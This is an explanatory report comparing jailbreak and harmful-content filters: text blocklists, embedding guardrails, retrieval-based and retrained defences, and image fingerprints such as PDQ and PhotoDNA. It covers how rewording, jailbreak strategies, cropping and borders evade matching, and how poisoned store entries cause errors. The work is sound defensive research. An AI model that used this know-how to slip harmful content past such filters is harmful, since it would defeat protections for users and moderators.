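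The experiment did not measure how many harmful answers of this kind a filter would catch. A filter tuned in the same way would probably miss most of them, since it would treat them much as it treated the human answers. Loosening the threshold would catch more but also raise more false flags. Some newer guardrails try to avoid this trade-off by generalising from a few flagged attacks. The catch rates of 80% to 97% with 15 million entries are therefore best read as results for altered copies, not for harmful text in general.

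### Later tests with newer language models

Before language models became common, software that swapped words often left much of the original in place. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a thesis, includes an older test of the plagiarism checker Turnitin on text that three such tools had reworded. Turnitin still reported between 31% and 74% of the text as matching, depending on the tool.

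Text reworded by a language model is much harder to match this way. PAN, a long-running series of text-analysis competitions, returned to plagiarism detection in 2025. In the task, described in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), programs received two scientific articles and had to find the paragraphs that a language model had reworded from one and placed in the other. A 2012 program that looks for shared runs of words found only 5% to 8% of the reworded material. The best embedding model found 82% to 83%, but only 45% to 58% of what it flagged was correct.

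The two studies matched words differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that word overlap beats embeddings. The 2012 program matched only sequences of several words, whereas BM25 counts single words in any order. Rewording breaks up the sequences but leaves many of the rarer words in place.

The 2025 competition also shows that embeddings easily flag lookalikes. Some paragraphs reworded the article's own text and had nothing to do with the other article. Two of the embedding models flagged these paragraphs more often than the genuine cases, one of them twice as often. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suspect this happened because they had deliberately paired articles on similar subjects.

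When the organisers ran the same programs on a plagiarism collection from 2012, the best embedding model found only 42% to 45% of the copied material. Part of the drop occurred because the program compared whole paragraphs, while the older collection called for smaller units. Even so, settings that suit one kind of rewording can fail on another, and a blocklist used for years will have to handle several kinds.

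The next competition was closer to a blocklist's task, because programs had to search a large collection. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models wrote 200 new articles, each drawing on two to four existing ones. The programs then had to find those sources among 100,000 stored articles.

| Search method | Sources in the top 10 | Sources in the top 100 |
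|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Embeddings | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| Both, one sentence at a time | 85.4% | 96.3% |

BM25, which matches words, beat the embedding model that had performed best a year earlier. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to science's specialised vocabulary, which often survives heavy paraphrasing, and add that the texts must be long enough to contain several such terms. By the same reasoning, word matching might work well on reworded technical instructions but poorly on threats in everyday language.

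The winning program combined both kinds of search. It looked up each sentence separately, then added up the evidence. Its developers found that single sentences worked better than longer stretches. One sentence may be too short to identify its source reliably, but many sentences matching the same entry are much stronger evidence. An operator could find a harmful passage inside a longer text this way, although each extra lookup adds another chance of a false match.

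These figures overstate how well a blocklist would work, for two reasons. First, the organisers had selected articles whose sources could still be traced. In a second, less selective set of 543 articles, BM25 and the embeddings scored almost the same in the top ten, at 55.0% and 53.3%, and the embeddings scored higher in the top hundred. Second, the competition scored only rankings. A search always returns a top ten, even for an article with no source in the store, so the results don't measure false positives.

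Larger language models did not consistently make detection harder. In 2025, the smallest model's rewordings were the easiest to find, but in 2026 the programs traced articles by the two larger models more successfully than those by the two smaller ones. None of these models was among the strongest of its time, so the tests can't establish how hard the best current models would make detection.

*RADAR* (2026), a study of fake news rewritten by language models, used search to fetch evidence for a separate detector. Embeddings also did better here, whichever model produced the rewrites. The rewrites often kept the overall event but changed the details, so the specific terms that help BM25 may have been less useful. Neither method is reliably better across all this work, but in the 2026 competition, a program that used both clearly outperformed either alone.

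### A similarity filter against a trained classifier

A trained classifier might handle altered text better because it doesn't need a close match. *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, 2026) compares the two approaches on a chatbot that answers questions about Japanese export controls and should refuse everything else.

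Their similarity filter was the reverse of a blocklist. It averaged the embeddings of 86 permitted questions and refused any question too far from that average. The researchers trained the classifier on the same 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones. They then tested both filters on 336 off-topic questions that they had altered, to five different degrees, to look relevant. The table shows the share that each filter refused at the lightest and heaviest degrees of alteration.

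| Embedding model | Similarity filter | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The largest of the five | 98.5% to 100% | 98.2% to 51.5% |
| The other four | 55–78% to 9–58% | 89–98% to 57–70% |

The similarity filter was more robust than the classifier with only one of the five embedding models, though Rzepka and colleagues conclude that it is the more robust of the two. With the other four, the classifier refused more of these questions at every degree of alteration. The similarity filter's result on the most heavily altered questions ranged from 9% to 100% depending on the embedding model, and this choice had a far bigger effect than the choice between the two kinds of filter.

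The researchers built both filters from Japanese examples and also tested them on 34 off-topic questions translated into English. The similarity filter refused between 79% and 100% of the translated questions, depending on the embedding, and the classifier refused between 97% and 100%.

Even the perfect scores call for caution, because the study did not measure how many new, legitimate questions each filter would refuse, and a filter that refused everything would also score 100%. The best result also may not carry over to a blocklist. The similarity filter correctly refused off-topic questions when alterations moved them away from the permitted ones, but a blocklist filter lets a harmful text through if rewording moves it away from the blocklist's entries.

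## Language-model filters that grow from flagged examples

When a reworded attack gets past a blocklist, the operator can store that version too. How much this helps depends on whether the new entry also catches attacks not yet stored. Several research groups have measured this for guardrails that learn from flagged examples. Most of these guardrails either show the closest entries to a language model, which decides whether to block, or use the examples to retrain a classifier. Few block text solely because it is close to an entry.

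### What extra entries add

Class-RAG, Meta's hybrid of lookup and classifier, provides the most direct measurement of how a filter performs as its store of examples grows. For each prompt, its trained model receives the two closest harmful entries and the two closest harmless ones from the store. Chen and colleagues trained this model on one collection of image-generator prompts and filled the store with 7,050 entries from the same collection. They then tested the system on a second collection, I2P++, while adding up to 1,691 entries from outside the first.

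They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. A filter has one catch rate and one precision at each threshold, and the curve plots these pairs for every threshold. The area is 1 if the filter ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and about equal to the share of prompts that are harmful if it ranks them at random.

| Entries added | Score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
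| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

Each score is an average over the plain prompts and eight versions altered with typing errors, extra spaces and similar changes. On the plain prompts alone, the score rose from 0.229 to 0.791. (One of the paper's tables gives the final average as 0.912, apparently a misprint, since the nine scores behind it average 0.68.) The first 212 entries raised the score more than the next 1,479 combined, although the last doubling of the number of added entries raised it more than either of the previous two doublings.

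The gain was large partly because the new entries came from the same two collections as the test prompts. This setup resembles a service whose users keep sending the same kinds of material. On the other test collection, which was closer to the original training data, the score rose only from 0.914 to 0.974.

To choose the entries, the researchers grouped similar prompts, kept one from each group and dropped any prompt that formed a group by itself. An entry chosen this way probably covers more new material than a typical flagged example.

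Of the 1,691 added entries, 991 were harmless. Every harmless prompt in I2P++ is a photo caption, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to recognise captions. The experiment therefore supports adding labelled examples of both kinds, but it doesn't show how much the harmful ones would have helped alone. The score also doesn't measure how many harmless prompts the filter would block at a given threshold.

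In a further test, Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the original store, so that harmful entries counted as safe and safe ones as harmful. The model then changed its verdict on more than 99% of the safe prompts but on only 12% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying language model. An operator who stores a harmless example as harmful by mistake is therefore likely to see false alarms, and adding harmless examples may be a weak way to correct them.

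### Learning from a handful of attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a filter can block a new kind of jailbreak after its operator has seen only a few examples. It compared five defences against six attack strategies. The test attacks included "repeats", which applied a known strategy to a new harmful request, and "variants", which changed the strategy in a way the defences had not seen. For each strategy, a language model also made 1,000 attempts to imitate the observed attacks, and all five defences could learn from the results.

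| Defence | What it does with the examples | Loss on unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains a language model that screens prompts | Smaller |
| Regular expressions | Writes a text pattern for each example and blocks any prompt that fits one | Larger |
| Embedding classifier | Learns a boundary between attacks and harmless prompts in embedding space | Larger |
| Few-shot guard | Shows the five most similar examples to the model that screens prompts | Smaller |
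| Defence prompt | Adds a safety reminder written for a similar attack | Sometimes none |

Guard fine-tuning performed best on both repeats and variants, cutting the attacks' success rate by an average of 99.6% and 93.6% respectively with one observed example per strategy. Regular expressions were the other strong method on repeats, reducing the success rate more than fifteenfold from a single example. The embedding classifier ranked behind both on repeats and was one of the two methods whose effectiveness dropped most on variants.

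That ranking doesn't measure how well embedding-based blocklists work, because the embedding method was a logistic regression classifier and did not look for the nearest entry. The list of regular expressions works more like a blocklist, since each pattern comes from one example and a single match is enough to block a prompt. It declined sharply on variants, as the paraphrase experiments would suggest. Like a similarity-based blocklist, the few-shot guard looks up similar examples, but a language model decides whether to block, and the guard held up better. Similarity may therefore be more reliable for finding relevant examples than for deciding whether to block.

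All five defences refused more harmless requests than before, by margins that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. Fine-tuning increased these refusals the least, partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate and took its harmless training examples from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the harmless test requests.

The imitations cut the share of attacks that succeeded against the fine-tuned guard from 12% to 1.3%, averaged over repeats and variants. They also roughly halved the success rate against the regular expressions and the embedding classifier. A blocklist operator could store imitations too, but each one would be another entry that harmless outputs might match.

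The researchers wrote the variants in advance, so no attacker was probing the updated filters for weaknesses. They also assume that someone notices a successful attack soon afterwards. They acknowledge that responding quickly is a poor defence if a single harmful answer can do great damage.

### Finding the right entry

A growing store might make it harder to find the few entries that matter. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tested this with stores of 500 to 50,000 harmful prompts. They added a few examples of a new attack and checked whether the four entries closest to a fresh attack were of the right type. For two published attacks, Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, 8 to 16 added examples were enough for nearly perfect retrieval, even from the largest store. Accuracy was lower for attacks translated into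 another language. The researchers attributed this to multilingual prompts already in the store.

Attacks of the same type often share much of their wording, even when the harmful requests inside them differ. That probably makes them easier to find than separate attempts to get the same harmful information.

When a prompt matches stored ones, the system, called Safety Context Retrieval, gives the language model the matching prompts and safe replies to them as examples, then lets it answer rather than blocking the prompt. With 100 examples of each attack in the store, Skeleton Key's success rate fell from 53.4% to 20.4%, averaged over three models, and ReNeLLM's fell from 58.3% to 9.7%. With a fixed reminder to behave safely instead, the rates were 39.5% and 30.0%. The success rate of the translated attacks fell from 13.3% to zero, despite the poorer retrieval.

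Finding the right entry therefore does not always stop an attack, and an attack can sometimes be stopped without it. A strict blocklist would have stopped every prompt that matched an entry, including harmless ones. The researchers checked for side effects only on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, where scores changed little on average. How the retrieved examples affect harmless prompts that resemble attacks is therefore unknown.

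### Distance lookup and trained classifiers

Galinkin and Sablotny, who found no clear winner between nearest-entry lookup and trained classifiers, also tried averaging the labels of the ten closest entries. This made the lookup slightly worse, missing 12.6% of jailbreaks instead of 12.0% and falsely flagging 4.1% of other prompts instead of 3.1%. One plausible reason is that the store has few entries similar to a rare attack, so harmless entries outnumber them among the ten.

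They also tested two of their trained classifiers on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The classifier that did best on the original test missed 22% of jailbreaks there but 81% on ToxicChat. The other's miss rate rose from 24% to 30%, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.9% to 4.6%. They did not run the lookup method on ToxicChat, so we don't know whether it would have done better. Still, the results show that trained classifiers can also lose most of their catch rate when the material changes. A blocklist's decline over time is a reason to replace it only if the replacement declines less.

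In *RigorLLM*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took a weighted average of the results from a language-model guard and a nearest-neighbour search over stored and artificially generated examples. They reasoned that adding a string of characters to confuse the guard hardly changes a prompt's meaning, so the prompt should stay close to its neighbours. In their tests, the combined system detected all the harmful prompts with such strings. However, those attacks left the original request intact, which makes them easier for similarity search to detect than a thorough rewording.

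### Storing what to allow as well as what to block

A store of attacks contains no information about harmless requests that resemble them. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes filters that rely on such a store block too many harmless requests. In tests with AI agents, two earlier guards that learn from stored experience refused 28% to 53% of harmless tasks. A third guard, which screened chatbot prompts, refused only about 3% to 4% of harmless ones but missed 11% to 61% of attacks, depending on the type of attack.

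Each MEMBRANE entry briefly describes a type of attack, the conditions that justify blocking a request, and the similar-looking requests that the filter should allow. An entry for the blackmail message might list a threat made to obtain money as grounds for blocking and advice to victims as an exception. The system finds entries by embedding similarity, a language model then discards those that don't apply, and a second call to the model decides whether to block the request.

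The researchers built the system one part at a time, using 80 harmful and 80 harmless examples. The results below are averages over six kinds of jailbreak and the same requests undisguised.

| What the filter has | Attacks caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No store | 47.2% | 4.3% |
| Raw examples with their verdicts | 57.6% | 1.9% |
| Descriptions of attacks | 84.5% | 13.7% |
| Descriptions with conditions and exceptions | 86.3% | 12.2% |
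| The same, learned from matched harmful and harmless requests | 86.8% | 3.7% |
| The same, with the relevance check | 88.8% | 3.9% |

Storing raw examples, the method closest to an ordinary blocklist, raised the catch rate by only ten points. Descriptions of attacks raised it far more because one entry could cover requests on many subjects, but they also tripled the refusals of harmless requests. Adding a place to record exceptions barely reduced those refusals until the system learned from pairs of harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. AI agents showed a similar pattern. Their refusals of harmless tasks rose from 14.3% with no stored entries to 27.3% with descriptions alone, then fell to 13.2% once the system learned from matched pairs.

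Most of the harmless requests in the chatbot test did not look dangerous, which made them fairly easy, so Choi and colleagues also used two outside collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The store reduced refusals from 16.0% to 9.1% on one collection and from 56.9% to 33.5% on the other, harder one. A growing store can evidently lower the false-positive rate if its entries also record what to allow, an effect the simple probability formula leaves out.

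Most of the benefit came early. The first seven pairs of examples added about 20 points to a combined score (the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of harmless requests allowed), and the next 73 pairs added about 13. When later examples used a familiar strategy, the system usually revised an existing entry instead of creating a new one, so the store grew more slowly than the number of flagged attacks.

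A second experiment let the store grow during use. The researchers left one of six attack types out of the initial examples, then sent the chatbot filter a stream of 320 attacks of that type mixed with 320 harmless requests. The filter classified each request before learning from it. Averaged over the six types, its catch rate rose from 76.5% with a fixed store to 87.3% by the end of the stream. Against persuasion-based attacks, the hardest type, it rose from 53.4% to 73.0%.

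Refusals of harmless requests also rose in 11 of the 12 streams, six with chatbots and six with agents. The chatbot filter's average refusal rate for these requests rose from 3.4% to 4.5%. For agents facing persuasion attacks, the rate rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. Each stream had only a few hundred attacks, so the results can't show whether the increase levels off after years of additions. Each harmful request also came with a harmless counterpart, which an operator would have to find or write.

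Wrong entries mostly caused false alarms, as in Meta's label-swapping test. When a fifth of the added examples were harmless requests deliberately labelled as harmful, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. Harmful requests labelled as safe raised the attacks' success rate only from 2.1% to 2.5%. An attacker able to write entries directly into the store could raise refusals of harmless requests to 32.1%, but giving unchecked entries a tenth of the usual weight brought the rate back to 10.8%. Having someone confirm entries before they take full effect therefore mainly protects users making harmless requests, provided the reviewer judges the entries correctly.

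Detection also depends on the quality of the language model that reads the entries. The system caught 78% of persuasion attacks with an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 33% with a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. The full system took about 13 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware, or 2.3 seconds without the relevance check, whereas a plain similarity search needs no language model.

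### Sangfor's production record

Sangfor's automated retraining has the longest record from a working service. Between April and June 2026, customers' traffic exposed 15 threats that the company's guardrail didn't handle. According to Ming and colleagues, the automated process resolved 14 of them. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Before automation, the team could handle three or four new threats a month.

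The researchers describe six of the threats in detail. Three were disguises for familiar harmful requests, and three were subjects the guardrail had never learned to recognise. For each threat, staff spent about two hours confirming the problem and preparing the thirty or more starting examples. Language models generated the 4,000 or so training samples in about five hours, checking and selecting them took three more, and training took about six. Two of the threats needed a further training stage of about eight hours, which is why the total ranges from 16 to 24 hours.

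Ming and colleagues scored each version with F1, which combines precision and the catch rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate).

The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| New threat | Original version | First version trained on it | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
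| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Harmful role play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guardrail kept what it had learned because each round trained a fresh model on samples from every earlier round. Retraining therefore also needs a growing collection of examples, although the finished model doesn't search it. The guardrail's scores rose by up to three points on five general safety tests and fell by 0.2 on a sixth.

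To check that the gains were not limited to Sangfor's traffic, the researchers reproduced three published attacks that use the same kinds of disguise. Those test sets contained only harmful prompts, so precision was necessarily 100% and the catch rates can be calculated from the F1 scores. Between the original and final versions of the guardrail, the catch rates rose from about 60% to 89%, from 70% to 94% and from 56% to 86%. This is good evidence that the guardrail learned to recognise the disguises and did not merely memorise its examples.

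The researchers give false-positive rates for two threats. For gambling, the catch rate rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and the false-positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. For role play, the original version caught 97.4% of harmful prompts but blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Retraining barely changed the catch rate and cut the false-positive rate to 1.7%.

These figures don't measure how often the guardrail blocks ordinary users. According to the paper, the test sets came from traffic that the guardrail had misjudged, with some difficult harmless examples added. That would make the original version look worse than it was in general, although the selection can't have been strict if that version still caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts. The set for dangerous safety advice was also small, with 128 harmful and 56 harmless examples.

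Sangfor also uses similarity in the opposite way to a blocklist, to find traffic that is unlike anything in its training data. The system computes an embedding for each conversation and finds the ten nearest training examples. Its novelty score is the average distance to them:

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten nearest examples.

The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores and groups similar ones together. Once a group has at least 30 members, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. The grouping is necessary because about 1% of familiar traffic, or 10,000 conversations per million, would also pass the threshold.

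The novelty score could address a serious weakness of blocklists, which can't detect harm unlike their entries. However, Ming and colleagues say that unfamiliar subjects are discovered mainly through customers, and they don't report how many threats the score found. The score would miss a harmful request that closely resembles familiar harmless ones. A rival system in their comparison, which retrains when prompts look unusual, never reacted to the false claims about territory or the dangerous safety advice, because both looked like ordinary text.

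Ming and colleagues did not test their objection to methods that store past attacks, because their baselines included no such method. They compared eight guardrails that don't change after release with the one that retrains on unusual prompts. The point about having to see an attack first also applies to Sangfor, whose process starts from confirmed examples.

The evidence is mixed on the other criticism, that stored attacks generalise weakly to variants. They cite MEMBRANE as one example, but Choi and colleagues found that a store built from one type of attack worked fairly well against others, with an average combined score of 80.8, compared with 92.8 on the type it was built from. The criticism fits raw stored examples better, since these improved the catch rate only a little in the same study.

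### Adding entries or retraining

Choi and colleagues made the closest comparison of the two approaches. They retrained the same language model on exactly the examples their store had learned from, then tested the model and the store on a type of attack missing from those examples. One version of the store stayed fixed during the test, and the other kept learning.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless requests refused | Combined score |
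|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 76.5% | 3.4% | 84.8 |
| Store that kept learning | 87.3% | 4.5% | 90.9 |
| Retrained model | 99.1% | 17.5% to 20.4% | 88.9 |

The store that kept learning had the highest combined score, but unlike the retrained model, it had the advantage of being able to learn from the new attack. The retrained model scored higher than the fixed store, which had the same information as it did. It caught nearly all attacks by refusing far more prompts of every kind. On two outside collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, models retrained in this way refused 52.5% and 94.1% of prompts, compared with 9.1% and 33.5% for the store.

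The combined score gives equal weight to attacks and harmless requests, which makes the retrained model look better than it would be in use if attacks are rare. In a service where 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks, the retrained model would catch 99 of them and refuse roughly 1,900 harmless requests, a precision of about 5%. The store that kept learning would catch 87 and refuse about 450 harmless requests, a precision of about 16%. Both would refuse too many harmless requests to run comfortably without a further check.

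Peng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that retraining affected harmless requests less than the other methods they tested. The training data probably explain much of the difference. Peng and colleagues used 5,000 to 6,000 real and imitated attacks and an equal number of ordinary requests, then adjusted the threshold. Choi and colleagues used a small set of examples and didn't adjust the threshold. Sangfor's data included harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, and it reports false-positive rates for only two threats, both below 2%. Retraining seems to work well with thousands of varied examples, including difficult harmless ones, and badly with a few dozen.

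A store is the safer choice in the first hours after a new attack, when the operator has only a few examples, because a bad round of training can affect requests unrelated to the attack. Sangfor's results suggest that retraining gives stronger long-term protection once there is time to generate and check the data. The operator can use both, adding an entry to the store to cover the hours or days until a retrained model is ready. If the new model catches the same attack, the operator can then remove the entry, which would also slow the build-up of accidental matches.

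## Experiments on altered images

Image blocklists mostly have to recognise copies. When someone saves a harmful picture and posts it again, a phone or website may compress it, resize it or trim its edges. Researchers can imitate these changes on thousands of pictures and count how many copies still match.

### How PDQ and PhotoDNA compare pictures

PDQ is an image fingerprint that Facebook released as free software in 2019. Its design draws heavily on an older fingerprint, pHash, according to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019).

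PDQ first converts the picture to grey and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the small picture as a sum of wave patterns of light and dark, and keeps the strengths of 256 of the broadest patterns. Finally, it writes 1 for each pattern whose strength is above the median and 0 for the rest.

Suppose there were only eight strengths: 9, −4, 2, 7, −1, −6, 3 and 0. Their median is 1, so the code is 10110010. Compression might change the strengths slightly, to 8, −4, 0.5, 7, −1, −5, 3 and 1.5. The median is still 1, and the new code is 10010011, which differs in two places. Mild changes flip few bits because they move only strengths close to the median across it.

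The PDQ codes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about half of their 256 bits, or 128. The PDQ specification, as quoted on the software documentation site pkg.go.dev, defines a match as two codes that differ in at most 31 bits, or 12%.

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full algorithm, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, gives the likely steps. The program turns the picture grey, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks. For each block, it adds up how sharply the brightness rises and falls in the horizontal and vertical directions, which gives four numbers from 0 to 255. The fingerprint is therefore a list of 144 numbers, and the usual way to compare two lists **x** and **y** is the Euclidean distance:

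d = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²).

There is no official threshold. Steinebach considers a threshold of 150 to 175 a good compromise but adds that very large systems may need a stricter one. Two fingerprints are 150 apart if, for example, each of their 144 numbers differs by 12.5.

### Compression, resizing, cropping and borders

Compression and moderate resizing hardly affect either fingerprint. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested PDQ on 225,887 images of child abuse from ten Australian police investigations, with a match threshold of 30 bits. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images still matched, and about 95% kept exactly the same code. Thumbnails with a longer side of 256 pixels almost always matched, but PDQ was unreliable when that side was 32 pixels.

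Changes to the visible picture caused more misses. Adding short text left the vast majority of images within the threshold, but an opaque, detailed logo a quarter as large as the picture's shorter side pushed just over half past it. Dalins and colleagues call that logo an extreme case. Cropping was worse, since removing less than 5% of a picture typically prevented a match.

Steinebach found a similar pattern for PhotoDNA in two collections. Galaxy consists of 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, shrunk to 400 pixels on the longer side. The other consists of 40,000 varied photographs from the COCO collection, most 640 pixels on the longer side. The table shows the share of altered copies that still matched. The COCO figures come from adding up the distances Steinebach reports.

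| Change | Galaxy, threshold 150 | Galaxy, threshold 175 | COCO, threshold 150 | COCO, threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Resizing to 300 pixels | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Cropping nine rows and nine columns | 16.5% | 56.0% | 86.7% | 94.9% |

Cropping nine columns of pixels removes 2.3% of an image 400 pixels wide and 1.4% of one 640 pixels wide. That small difference may explain much of the gap between the two collections, although their content also differs. A catch rate for cropping therefore means little without the size of the crop. In the Galaxy set, a threshold of 250 would have caught 98.9% of these crops, but some different photographs also matched each other at that threshold.

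*Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2023) compared several fingerprints on the same 250,000 Flickr photographs. One fingerprint, NeuralHash, is a 96-bit code that Apple's software computes with a neural network. The table gives the average share of bits that each change to the images flipped.

| Change | PDQ | pHash | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
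| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Enlargement by half | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Small watermark | 10.3% | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| Cropping 5% from every side | 32.6% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| Black border added around the outside | 39.5% | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| Unrelated picture, for comparison | 50.0% | 49.0% | 49.7% |

At its 12% threshold, PDQ would clearly miss the average cropped or bordered copy. It would narrowly match the average watermarked copy, so it would miss many individual watermarked copies. These figures are average distances, not catch rates, and every fingerprint performed badly on at least a few pictures.

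The border result differs from that of a later test, probably because the two tests added borders differently. *Beyond Hamming Distance* (McKeown, 2025) measured how often a true copy scores closer to its original than an unrelated picture does, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. PDQ scored 1.000 on pictures with a border. That border covered the picture's edges and left the rest in place, whereas the 2023 border extended the picture, so after shrinking, everything inside it was smaller and in a different position. PDQ seems to tolerate losing part of a picture much better than having the whole picture shift. This would also explain the trouble with cropping. When McKeown cropped a quarter from the top and left, PDQ scored only 0.527, while NeuralHash scored 0.996.

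Some of these weaknesses come from how software compares codes, not from the codes themselves. On mirror images, PDQ scored 0.515 with the usual count of differing bits. McKeown arranged each code as a square, compared its odd and even rows and columns separately, and used the closer result in each direction. This raised the score to 1.000 without changing the codes. An operator who has kept no originals can't switch to a better fingerprinting method, but could still make an improvement like this. However, the score summarises all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false matches the new comparison would cause at a strict threshold.

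Researchers have also shown that deliberately altering a harmful picture can keep it from being matched, and that altering a harmless one can cause a false match. However, Ofcom noted in 2022 that there was little evidence of how well this would work against real systems.

### False matches between unrelated pictures

On ordinary photographs, PDQ's 256 bits come close to the ideal of being independent of one another. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million random pairs of Flickr pictures and found that their PDQ codes differed on average in exactly half the bits, with a standard deviation *s* of 0.0321 as a share of the code. For *n* independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be √(0.25/*n*), so PDQ's result is equivalent to about 0.25/*s*², or 243, tosses. Blockhash, another 256-bit fingerprint in the test, had a standard deviation of 0.0785, equivalent to only about 41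 tosses, so a code's length is a poor guide to its false-match rate.

This calculation describes typical pairs, but false matches come from unusual ones. Among the million pictures, more than 60,000 had one of just three codes under a fingerprint based on colour. Another fingerprint, Wavehash, gave 5,527 pictures the same code, even though its average distance between unrelated pictures was close to the ideal.

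Simple pictures are a common cause of such collisions. Steinebach computed PhotoDNA fingerprints for nine drawings of simple shapes, and two pairs of different drawings had identical fingerprints. One likely reason is that PhotoDNA's numbers stop at 255, so a strong edge and an even stronger one can get the same value. A blank picture has no edges, so by the steps above, its fingerprint should be 144 zeros. If one entered the store by mistake, every other blank picture would match it.

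As a partial safeguard against this problem, PDQ gives each picture a quality score, which is low when the picture has few distinct features. The specification recommends discarding fingerprints that score 49 or less. An operator who applies this rule before adding entries can keep out some of those that would match the largest number of harmless pictures.

Shared visual elements, such as borders, also make the hashes of unrelated pictures more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around every picture, the average pHash distance between unrelated pictures fell from 49% to 43% of the bits, or about four bits out of 64. This is roughly equivalent to loosening the threshold by four bits. In the idealised model of a 64-bit code, loosening it by three bits was enough to raise the false-match rate about a hundredfold. A store full of screenshots with the same frame could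 therefore have far more false matches than expected for its size. The average distance fell only slightly for PDQ and hardly at all for NeuralHash.

Different pictures can share a code even without a border or a plain background. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* describes a search for matching codes among 1.43 million pictures from the ImageNet collection. Ofcom reproduces one result, in which two clearly different, unedited pictures have the same NeuralHash code.

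Photographs of faces cause more false matches than those of most other subjects. The most recent evaluation, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), tested PhotoDNA and NeuralHash by comparing each of 202,599 celebrity photographs with all the others. Neither function produced any false matches on a second collection, which contained no people.

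| PhotoDNA on faces | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of different pictures that matched | 1 | 32 |
| False matches per comparison | about 1 in 20 billion | about 1 in 600 million |
| Pictures that falsely matched any other in the set | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Pairs that should have matched but did not | 24.1% | 17.8% |

The researchers ran leaked PhotoDNA code but state that the results hold for the version now in use. NeuralHash had 12 false matches on the same photographs, although the researchers counted only identical codes. When they blurred the photographs heavily, it had 270. On faces, its 96 bits produced as many collisions as about 31 independent bits would.

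The last row of the table looks much worse than Steinebach's results because it covers more than altered copies of a single photograph, which are all Steinebach measured. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted pairs that a person would call the same or nearly the same, including separate photographs of someone in almost the same pose. PhotoDNA can therefore match 98% of compressed copies and still miss a quarter of these pairs.

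Their false matches also appeared at smaller distances than those of Steinebach, who found none below 200. The new test used faces, and it also made about 20 billion comparisons, compared with fewer than 100 million in Steinebach's, so rare false matches had far more chances to occur. Excluding versions of the same photograph, the closest pairs in COCO included shots from the same series, such as giraffes that had moved their heads. These matches should count as errors for a tool meant to find copies, but a blocklist operator might welcome them, since another photograph of the same abuse is probably harmful too.

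### The one-in-a-trillion claim

Steinebach cites a study by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children that put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate below one in a trillion and its miss rate below 2%. He treats these figures with caution because little is known about how the study reached them, and he suspects that they mix test results with mathematical assumptions. The miss rate is plausible for compressed images, but on the Galaxy pictures PhotoDNA missed 44% of the nine-row crops even at a threshold of 175.

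To be 95% confident from direct testing that the false-match rate is below one in a trillion, a researcher would need about 3 trillion comparisons without a false match, which means comparing every pair among roughly 2.4 million different pictures. Steinebach's tests were far too small to confirm or refute the claim.

The test on faces made 20 billion comparisons. If PhotoDNA had one false match per trillion comparisons, as claimed, a test of that size would have had only about a 2% chance of producing any. It produced 32 at the looser threshold, which rules out the claimed rate for pictures like these at that setting. The rate could still hold for more varied pictures or a stricter threshold.

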